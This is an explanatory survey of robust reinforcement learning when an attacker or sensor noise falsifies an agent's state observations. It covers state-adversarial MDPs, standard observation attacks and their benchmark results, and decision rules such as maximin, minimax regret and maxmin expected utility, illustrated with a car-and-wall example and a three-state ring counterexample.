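# Robust reinforcement learning when the true state is uncertain: worst-case and consistency objectives

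## Acting on an observation that may be false

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward. It chooses each action based on an observation of its surroundings, but sensor noise or deliberate tampering can make that observation wrong. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists tampering with observations among the most heavily studied attacks on these agents.

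Suppose a car steers by satellite position readings along a road with a wall on its right. The reading puts the car two metres from the wall, but it is actually one metre away. A driving rule learned on exact positions moves the car one metre to the right, which would be safe at the reported position but scrapes the wall at the real one. The road and steering behave as they did in training, and only the reading is wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a case of this kind.

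The car could instead have learned to pursue one of three aims, and the right choice is not obvious. It could take the same action at every position near the reported one, choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, or estimate how likely each position is and weigh the outcomes accordingly. These aims lead to different training methods and behaviour, and stating them exactly requires some standard formal definitions.

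### States, returns and values

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

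The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting has the same effect on the expected total as ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Experiments mostly report the undiscounted total over one episode.

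The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policy that takes the action with the highest optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state is best from every starting state. When observations can be false, there may be no deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

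Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience, without knowing $P$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the Bellman target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted current estimate of the best next action's value. When there are too many states to store $Q$ in a table, a neural network can approximate it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes such a deep Q-network (DQN) for video games, which takes the last four screen images as input and outputs one value per action. The agent usually takes the highest-valued action but occasionally takes a random one to explore. It stores its experience and trains on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order.

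Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage, meaning actions that did better than the policy does on average from that state, and lower the probability of the others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced, alternates between collecting a batch of experience and making several passes of optimisation over it. To stop those passes from wrecking the policy, it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

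$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage and $c$ is typically 0.2. Pushing a good action's ratio past 1.2 then earns nothing further. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. PPO also copes with continuous actions such as joint torques, whereas a DQN needs a finite list of actions to rank.

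### What the attacker may do

Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem of false observations as the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an attacker $\nu$ alters what the agent observes but not the environment itself. At each step, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and shows the agent an observation $\nu(s)$. The agent chooses an action $a$ based on that observation alone, but the reward $R(s,a)$ and the next state depend on the action and the true state $s$.

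Without limits the attacker could show anything and the problem would be trivial. The model therefore confines $\nu(s)$ to a perturbation set $B(s)$, usually all observations within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of the true state:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm means that no single coordinate or pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. This limit applies separately at each step. Because distance is symmetric, an agent that knows $\epsilon$ and has a single observation can be sure only that the true state lies within $\epsilon$ of that observation.

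The value of a policy under attack follows the ordinary equation with one substitution, $\nu(s)$ for $s$ inside the policy:

$$V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s') \Big].$$

A policy's worst-case value is the lowest expected return that any permitted attacker can force. Researchers report two related quantities from experiments, the natural return, which the agent collects when nobody alters its observations, and the return under a stated attack.

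The model makes generous assumptions about both the attacker and the agent. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows the environment and the agent's policy and can attack at every step. Few real attackers have these advantages, but the attacker also represents the worst noise a sensor might produce, and a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its expected return under any error within the same budget. The agent usually has access to true states during training. In the experiments in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the agent acts on altered observations during training, while the Q-learning update uses the true states before and after each step. These true states are available in a simulator but not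 to a car on the road. Not every method uses them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained agents against a learned attacker and reported worse results when the agent's update used true states instead of altered ones.

False observations can defeat an agent that uses no neural network, so the weakness does not come only from networks misreading slightly altered images. In the 2021 paper's example, an agent follows an exactly computed policy in a small grid world, with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. Without interference, it walks to the target. An attacker who can only shift the reported cell to a neighbouring one repeatedly steers it into a trap. A better image reader would not have helped, because the policy did not account for the possibility that the reported position was wrong.

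### Uncertain dynamics and altered actions

"Robust reinforcement learning" often refers to problems other than false observations. In a robust MDP, as surveyed by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), the transition probabilities are known only to lie within an uncertainty set. The agent sees its true state and prepares for the worst dynamics in the set. For the car, this means the position reading is correct but the road may be icy. Other researchers alter the agent's chosen action before it is executed, as if the wheel turned less than the driver intended, or train an opponent that pushes the agent's body.

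When a fixed opponent pushes the agent or changes its actions, the agent still observes its true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP with unusual dynamics. An opponent that alters observations hides the true state from the agent, which makes the problem partially observable and puts it in a harder class than an MDP.

Yet an observation attack, unlike a shove, can only make the agent take actions that it would already take somewhere in the perturbation set. This is because, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, showing $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$ amounts to replacing the agent's policy at $s$ with its policy at $\nu(s)$. If the agent acts identically across the set, the attack has no effect, although the shared action may still be a poor one.

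### Weighing the possible true states

There is an older theory of acting without seeing the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s')$, the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s'$. (In the general version it may depend on the action too.) The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the possible true states, and after taking action $a$ and observing $o$ revises it by Bayes' rule:

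$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state under the old belief and the dynamics, the factor $O(o \mid s')$ weights each state by the probability of observing $o$ there, and the denominator makes the result sum to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this belief contains all the information in the agent's past that is relevant to its present state.

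They illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of cells 1, 2 and 4 and tries to move east. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks it. Before the agent observes anything, its updated belief for cells 1 to 4 is 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then does not observe the goal, so the probability of cell 3 becomes zero, and dividing the rest by their sum gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second eastward move without observing the goal, the belief in cell 4 is 0.736.

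The formula requires $O$, which the attacker determines in an SA-MDP. Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the wall being one or two metres away, then receives a reading of two metres. If the sensor errs at random one time in ten, the probability that the wall is one metre away falls to 10%. If an attacker reports two metres regardless of the truth, the reading carries no information and the probability stays at 50%. If the attacker always reports the wrong distance, the probability rises to 100%. The agent cannot tell from the reading alone which case applies.

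Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that a fixed attacker turns the SA-MDP into a POMDP, which the agent could in principle solve if it knew the attacker's policy. On their grid world, a standard POMDP solver found a policy with memory that earned close to the full reward under attack. But the agent does not know the attacker's policy when it is deployed, and Sun and Zheng note that during training this policy keeps changing in response to the agent. The belief update also needs the transition probabilities, which DQN and PPO do not learn, and exact POMDP solvers cannot handle problems as large as those in deep reinforcement learning. Methods that use beliefs therefore either guess the attacker's policy or drop the probabilities and track only which states remain possible.

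### The attacks used as yardsticks

Nobody can compute the worst-case value of a large neural policy exactly, so researchers estimate it by attacking the policy. Five attacks recur.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from image classification. It takes a fixed number of small steps, guided by the network's gradients, to search the perturbation set for an observation that makes the agent choose an action other than its preferred one.

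The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation at which the policy's action probabilities differ most from those at the true state. It is easy to apply because it needs no estimate of value, but the largest change in these probabilities is not always the most harmful.

In a Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker learns its own estimate of the agent's action values, then searches for an observation that makes the agent take a low-valued action. Zhang and colleagues proposed both this attack and MAD, and in 2020 tested them on a one-legged hopping robot trained using PPO without any defence. The robot's return fell from 3,168 to 1,505 under MAD and to 779 under Robust Sarsa.

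All of these attacks choose each observation separately, but damage in reinforcement learning builds up over time because a bad action leaves the agent in a worse state, where the next attack begins. An attacker that plans ahead may forgo a small mistake now to cause a larger loss later. Such an attacker can be trained, because against a fixed policy the attacker's problem is an MDP whose reward is the agent's loss. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained one with PPO. On a simulated four-legged robot, the Robust Sarsa attack cut the return from 5,687 to 268, which roughly means the robot stopped walking. The learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

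Learning to alter whole images in this way takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, splits the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement which way to push the agent's choice of action, and the actor computes an observation that pushes it that way. In Atari games, the director handles at most 18 actions instead of thousands of pixels.

No attack is strongest everywhere. Venkatesh and colleagues found that ten steps of PGD barely lowered an undefended agent's score in a continuous grid world (from 4.08 to 4.06), while a search matched to the agent's decision rule lowered it to −20.75. But in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), PGD cut an undefended hopper's score from 4,128 to 128, slightly below the 167 it scored under PA-AD.

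### The test environments

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which jointed robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. The observation is a short list of positions and velocities, with 11 numbers for Hopper and 111 for Ant. In the Atari games, the agent sees screen images and chooses from a handful of actions. In the highway simulators, a car earns reward by covering distance without a serious collision. Grid worlds are small enough for exact calculation. The one in the table subtracts 1 point per step, adds 10 for reaching the gold and subtracts 10 for hitting a bomb.

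| Environment | Undefended agent, no attack | Same agent under attack | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 3,167 | 636 | learned attacker | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| Walker2d (MuJoCo) | 4,472 | 1,086 | learned attacker | same |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 7,117 | −660 | learned attacker | same |
| Ant (MuJoCo) | 5,687 | −872 | learned attacker | same |
| Pong (Atari) | 21 | −21 | PGD | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 |
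| Freeway (Atari) | 34 | 0 | PGD | same |
| Highway driving | 24.8 | 13.6 | MAD | Belaire and colleagues |
| Highway merging | 14.9 | 10.2 | MAD | same |
| 5×5 grid world | 7.35 | −612 | learned attackers | Venkatesh and colleagues |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so its table entries are the best and worst possible scores. The MuJoCo tasks have no fixed maximum, and what counts as a good score depends on the training run. The undefended Hopper agent scores 3,167 in one paper and 4,128 in another, so a defence is best judged against the undefended agent in the same paper. Attack budgets are even harder to compare. The Atari attacks in the table change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, which no player would notice, whereas the grid-world attacker may move the agent's reported position by a full cell on a board five cells wide.

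## One decision under five rules

In the earlier example, the car's position reading may be wrong. Here, the reading puts the wall two metres away and is consistent with just two true states: $s_1$, where the wall is two metres away, and $s_2$, where it is one metre away. The car can move right by one metre (action A) or half a metre (B), or hold its course (C). The values below are made up, and each is the total reward the car will receive from that point on.

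| Action | Value in $s_1$ | Value in $s_2$ | Lowest value | Regret in $s_1$ | Regret in $s_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that trusts its reading looks only at $s_1$ and picks A. The maximin rule picks the action whose lowest value over the possible true states is highest, which is C. Regret is the gap between what an action yields in a state and what the best action there would have yielded, and the minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. With $Q(s,a)$ for the values in the table and $S$ for the set of states that fit the reading, the two rules are

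$$\max_a \min_{s \in S} Q(s,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_a \max_{s \in S} \Big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

An agent with a belief also needs the probability $p$ that the true state is $s_2$. Trusting the reading amounts to setting $p$ to zero. The expected values are $10 - 30p$ for A, $7 - 7p$ for B and 2 for C, so A is best when $p$ is below 3/23 (about 0.13), B is best between 3/23 and 5/7 (about 0.71), and C is best above 5/7.

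### Keeping the action unchanged

A consistency objective penalises a policy for changing its action between nearby observations, so it applies to the policy as a whole and cannot rank A, B and C at a single reading. Suppose the car faces this choice many times, $s_2$ occurs 5% of the time, and an attacker can show either reading in either state. When the readings are accurate, the best policy plays A in $s_1$ and C in $s_2$ and averages 9.6. An attacker who swaps the two readings cuts the average to 0.9.

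Most of that loss comes from false alarms, not from hitting the wall. False alarms make the car hold its course when it has room to move, and they account for 7.6 points of the average loss. Hiding $s_2$ from the car accounts for the other 1.1 points.

A policy that always plays A averages 8.5 with or without the attack, because changing the reading can't change its action. But it loses 20 whenever $s_2$ occurs, even if nobody has altered the reading.

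| Policy | $s_2$ 5% of the time: accurate | $s_2$ 5%: swapped | $s_2$ 50% of the time: accurate | $s_2$ 50%: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in $s_1$, C in $s_2$ | 9.6 | 0.9 | 6 | −9 |
| Always A | 8.5 | 8.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Always B | 6.65 | 6.65 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last three policies are all perfectly consistent, so a consistency penalty is the same for all of them, however good or bad their actions are. The rest of the training objective determines which one is learned. If that objective is the ordinary return, training will lead to A when $s_2$ is rare and to B when $s_2$ occurs half the time.

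*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a driving simulator, where five trained agents all scored about 22 without attacks. Attacks changed the action of RADIAL, an agent trained for consistency, only 5% of the time, the lowest rate of the five, but RADIAL also had the lowest score under attack, 4.16. An agent trained to limit a form of regret changed its action in 60% of the attacks and scored 20.1. Frequent changes weren't necessary for a high score, since a second regret-trained agent changed its action 10% of the time and scored 18. In this example set, the rate at which attacks changed the action was a poor guide to how much they lowered the score, though the percentages are rough because there were only six to eight attempted attacks per agent.

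### Maximin and the unlikely disaster

The maximin rule comes from Abraham Wald, who stated it as minimising the largest loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called such a solution reasonable in general when no prior probabilities exist or the experimenter does not know them. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, it is the choice that maximises expected value under the least favourable prior. In the example, that prior is any $p$ of 5/7 or more, so a maximin car drives as if the wall were quite likely to be close.

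The standard objection to maximin is that the choice can depend entirely on a very unlikely disaster. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin selects the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. The car would likewise hold its course if $s_2$ had a probability of one in a million, giving up almost 8 points each time. Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but he argued that this happens only where it does about as well as maximising expected value.

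This objection is weaker when there is an attacker. The probability of $s_2$ after a reading of $s_1$ then depends on how the attacker alters the readings. The agent does not know this, as in Wald's case of an unknown prior, so it may have no basis for assuming that the probability is small.

That defence is weaker when the frequency of $s_2$ is known. Suppose again that $s_2$ occurs 5% of the time. The wall is then close that often, whatever the attacker does to the readings. An agent that applies the maximin rule at each reading always plays C and averages 2, while always playing A averages 8.5 under the worst possible attack. So applying the maximin rule one reading at a time can fail to produce the policy with the highest worst-case value. In this example, the rule does produce that policy if nobody knows how often $s_2$ occurs, because the worst case then includes a road on which the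 wall is always close.

Savage (1972) raised a different objection, that maximin can ignore evidence. *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, describes a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is sound. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is not. Under maximin he replaces the ladder, whatever tests of it tend to show. The same problem arises if the car has a second sensor, free and beyond the attacker's reach, that identifies the state correctly 99% of the time. No action beats C in $s_2$, so any plan that sometimes acts on a mistaken "$s_1$" earns less than 2 there. The maximin choice is therefore still to play C, whatever the sensor shows.

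### Regret and the unwanted option

Savage's remedy was to apply the worst-case rule to regret, which he called "loss" because he thought "regret" too charged with emotion. With the second sensor, a car that plays A when the sensor indicates $s_1$ and C otherwise has an expected regret of 0.08 in $s_1$ and 0.22 in $s_2$. Under minimax regret, the car uses the sensor. Savage reported that Wald was tentatively sympathetic to this version of the rule. The two versions coincide when the best action earns exactly zero in every state, and Wald had treated such problems as typical.

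But minimax regret also has a defect, which Herman Chernoff pointed out. Adding an action that the rule rejects can change its choice among the other actions. If we add a fourth action D to the example, worth 30 in $s_1$ and −100 in $s_2$, the best available value in $s_1$ rises from 10 to 30. The largest regrets of A, B and C become 22, 23 and 28, and D's is 102. The rule rejects D, but it now picks A instead of B. Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese.

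Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best action. It is a rule of thumb for cases where a person's probabilities are too vague to act on, and it is most persuasive when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the alternatives risk. B meets that condition here, since its largest regret is 3, compared with 8 and 22 for the alternatives. Savage later lost confidence in minimax rules, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

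Randomising can slightly reduce the worst-case expected regret. If the car chooses A with probability 1/23 and B otherwise, its expected regret is about 2.87 in both states, compared with a maximum of 3 if it always chooses B. Randomising cannot improve on maximin's guarantee of 2, because no action earns more than 2 in $s_2$.

### Looking only at the extremes

Maximin ignores everything except the worst outcome. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its best and worst values, with weight $w$ on the best:

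$$H(a) = w \max_{s \in S} Q(s,a) + (1-w) \min_{s \in S} Q(s,a).$$

In the example, this rule picks C when $w$ is below 2/7, B when $w$ is between 2/7 and 20/23, and A above that. These thresholds match the belief thresholds, with $w$ in place of $1-p$, only because A and B both do best in $s_1$. Since $w$ expresses optimism and carries no information about the road, an action worth 0 in $s_1$ and 7 in $s_2$ would get the same score as B, even if $s_2$ almost never occurred.

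With more than two states, the rule also ignores every payoff except the best and the worst. An action worth 10 in ninety-nine states and −20 in one gets the same score as an action worth −20 in ninety-nine states and 10 in one. This is a serious drawback when a perturbation set may contain thousands of possible images.

Hurwicz argued that an agent with no idea which states are likelier should rank options only by their best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his argument. Relabelling the states should not change the agent's preferences, and neither should merging two states if each option gives the same outcome in both. For example, the options (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) over three states become (0, 10) and (10, 0) when the first two states are merged. These differ only in labelling, so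 the agent must be indifferent between the original options. Relabelling turns (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10), so the agent must also be indifferent between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). An option with a middle value between 0 and 10 lies between these two, so it must rank equally with both. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reached a similar result from two axioms without listing any states.

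The argument is valid, but it can equally be a reason to doubt its premises. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* notes that the premises become contradictory if the agent also strictly prefers an option that is never worse and sometimes better, as (0, 10, 10) is. Its author likes Hurwicz's approach but now considers the focus on extremes too restrictive. To count the middle cases, an agent has to make some assumption about how likely they are.

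### One belief or several

Expected value counts every case, but it requires a probability for each. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a problem that Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn fits these preferences. Preferring the first urn for black implies that black has a chance below one half in the second, and preferring it for red implies the same about red, but the two chances must add up to one.

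Their proposal replaces the single belief with a set $\mathcal{B}$ of beliefs and judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set:

$$\max_a \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{s} b(s)\, Q(s,a).$$

If the car's designers think $p$ lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.30, then A's expected value is at least 1, B's is at least 4.9 and C's is exactly 2, so the rule picks B. When the set contains only one belief, the rule is the same as maximizing ordinary expected value, and when it contains every possible belief, the rule is the same as Wald's maximin. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent follows this rule exactly when its preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. The distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off, because a mixture can hedge.

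Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, objected that treating choices like Ellsberg's as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including an aversion to information. In the attacked car example, the probability of $s_2$ is known to be 5% before the car reads its sensor, so the car would play A and expect 8.5. After the reading, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the attacker. If the car updates on every possible attacker and then takes the minimum, it plays C whichever reading it gets and earns 2, so it would have done better with the sensor off. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that such effects reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous. That may be right, but the practical problem remains that an agent that commits to a plan before the reading can behave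 differently from one that decides after it, even if both use the same set of beliefs.

### When the choice repeats

These calculations all treat the values in the table as fixed, but when an agent keeps acting, the values depend on its policy and on the attacker. The −20 for A in $s_2$ includes the results of acting on later readings, some of them false. A car that brakes at the next warning might lose only 5 there, while one that the attacker can fool again might lose 50. Choosing a policy by any of these rules therefore requires values that depend on the policy chosen.

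The present action also affects how much harm later attacks can do. For example, holding course may bring the car to a stretch where the wall is ten metres away, so a one-metre error is harmless.

Ordinary reinforcement learning handles long horizons by working backwards, since the best policy from the next step onwards is always part of a best policy from now. Belaire and colleagues point out that minimax regret lacks this property. A policy that minimises the largest regret over a whole drive may not minimise it over the second half, so a Q-learning-style update, which computes each step's value from the next step's value, has no theoretical guarantee of finding such a policy.

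## Whether one policy can be best in every state

In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every starting state, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. The agent loses that freedom when an attacker can falsify its observations. It then takes the same action in every state that the attacker presents as the same observation, and an action that helps in one of those states may do harm in another.

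An optimal robust policy has a worst-case value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved that some SA-MDPs have no such policy. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ordinary optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy as long as no permitted attack changes which action is best. The two results are compatible because some SA-MDPs don't meet this condition. How useful the 2024 result is in practice depends on how often the condition holds.

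### The worst attack on a fixed policy

Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is much easier than finding the best defence, because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The worst-case value $\underline{V}_\pi$ of a fixed policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\underline{V}_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \underline{V}_\pi(s') \Big].$$

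This is the earlier equation for a policy under attack, with a minimum over the perturbation set instead of a particular attacker's choice. We can solve it by starting with any guess at the values, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with each result until the values converge.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this always works, because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a given observation, the guesses affect the result only through the discounted value of the next state, so the results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the lowest result over the same set of observations cannot widen that gap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each round removes at least 1% of the remaining error, so about 460 rounds cut it to a hundredth of its initial size.

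The solution also gives the attack, which is to show the minimising observation in each state. One deterministic attacker with no memory is therefore the worst from every starting state.

### Three states and two actions

In the counterexample from Zhang and colleagues, three states form a ring. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next one, from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$, and from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. It earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$ or for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. (The transition list in their appendix contains misprints, but their rewards and values fit this ring.) The attacker may report any state as any other, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step collects a discounted total of 100.

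| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The ordinary optimal policy moves in $S_1$ and stays in the other two states. The attacker can keep the agent from ever earning any reward by reporting $S_2$ when the agent is in $S_1$, so that it stays, and reporting $S_1$ when the agent is in either of the other states, so that it moves.

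Of the eight deterministic policies, six use both actions. Against any of these, the attacker can always show an observation that makes the agent take the action that earns nothing in the current state, so all six have a value of zero. The attacker cannot influence the other two, always staying and always moving, because they ignore the observation.

An agent that tosses a coin at every step ignores the observation too, and it collects 50 from every state. No deterministic policy does at least as well everywhere, since always staying earns nothing from $S_1$ and always moving earns less from all three states. So randomising can be necessary, which is never true in an ordinary MDP. (The coin toss is also the extreme case of a bound, taken up with consistency training, that limits the loss under attack by how much the policy's action probabilities can change.)

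The example also has no optimal robust policy. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, as always staying does, and so would have to stay with probability 1 at every step there. In $S_2$ the attacker can show the agent any of the three observations, so the policy would have to stay on all three. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin toss earns 50.

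Staying with probability 0.9 beats the coin toss from every state, as the last row of the table shows. Raising the probability further creates a trade-off between states. At 0.99, the value from $S_2$ rises to about 85, but the value from $S_1$ drops to about 43. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of optimality is probably unsuitable for SA-MDPs, and suggested finding a different one or allowing policies with memory.

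### Settling for a starting distribution

The simplest change of definition is to stop asking for the best value in every state and to maximise a weighted average,

$$\max_\pi \sum_s \mu(s)\, \underline{V}_\pi(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this objective for teams of agents, each with its own attacker, and a single agent is a special case. They confirmed that a policy best in every state need not exist for teams, and proved that a policy maximising the average always does when states and actions are finite. For one agent this is easy to see, because the worst-case value changes continuously with the policy's probabilities, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.

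In the ring, the best memoryless policy depends on the starting distribution $\mu$. An attacker can show the same observation at every step, so a memoryless policy gains nothing from responding differently to different observations, and only the probability $p$ of staying matters. If all three starting states are equally likely, the average value is $100(1+p)/3$, which peaks at 66.7 when the agent always stays. If the agent always starts in $S_1$, the best memoryless policy stays about 90% of the time and has a value of about 61.

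The new definition therefore guarantees that a best policy exists, but which states that policy does poorly in depends on the starting distribution. An agent that always stays has the best average from a uniform start, yet it gets nothing in the one run in three that begins in $S_1$, which matters to a designer who cares about every run.

### What memory adds

In the ring, an agent with memory can guarantee far more than any memoryless policy. If it knows it starts in $S_1$, it can move once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever the attacker shows it. If it doesn't know where it starts but can see its rewards, it can stay for one step as a test. A reward of 1 means it is in $S_2$ or $S_3$ and should keep staying, while a reward of 0 means it is in $S_1$ and should move once, then stay. This earns 99 from $S_1$ and 100 from the other states.

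Even with memory, no policy in this example is best in every state. The agent has nothing to remember on the first step, and the attacker can show it the same observation in all three states. On that step, the agent must move to get 100 from $S_1$ but stay to get 100 from $S_2$.

If the attacker's rule is fixed and the agent knows it, however, the problem is a POMDP, with a best action for each belief. For example, the attacker that defeated the ordinary optimal policy reported $S_2$ in $S_1$ and $S_1$ elsewhere. An agent that knows this can reverse the reports, moving when it sees $S_2$ and staying when it sees $S_1$, and collect the full 100. Han and colleagues note a related case in which the attacker always applies the same one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling hides nothing, so a single agent faces an ordinary MDP with renamed states. But an agent that reverses the reports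 earns nothing once the attacker changes the rule, so a defence built for one attacker can be worthless against another.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker, knowing that policy, picks the most damaging reply. The optimal defence is the policy with the highest value after that reply. Value here means expected return from a starting distribution, so the conflict between states does not arise. The paper shows that the game can be rewritten as one played in turns, where the attacker alters the observation and the agent then acts without seeing the true state. If the attacker's only goal is to minimise the agent's return, any Nash equilibrium of the rewritten game (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone)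 gives an optimal defence.

In general, that defence depends on the agent's whole history, and so does the attacker's best reply to it. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard even if neither side can use memory, because finding the best response to a fixed attack already amounts to solving a POMDP. Planning an optimal attack on a fixed policy takes only polynomial time.

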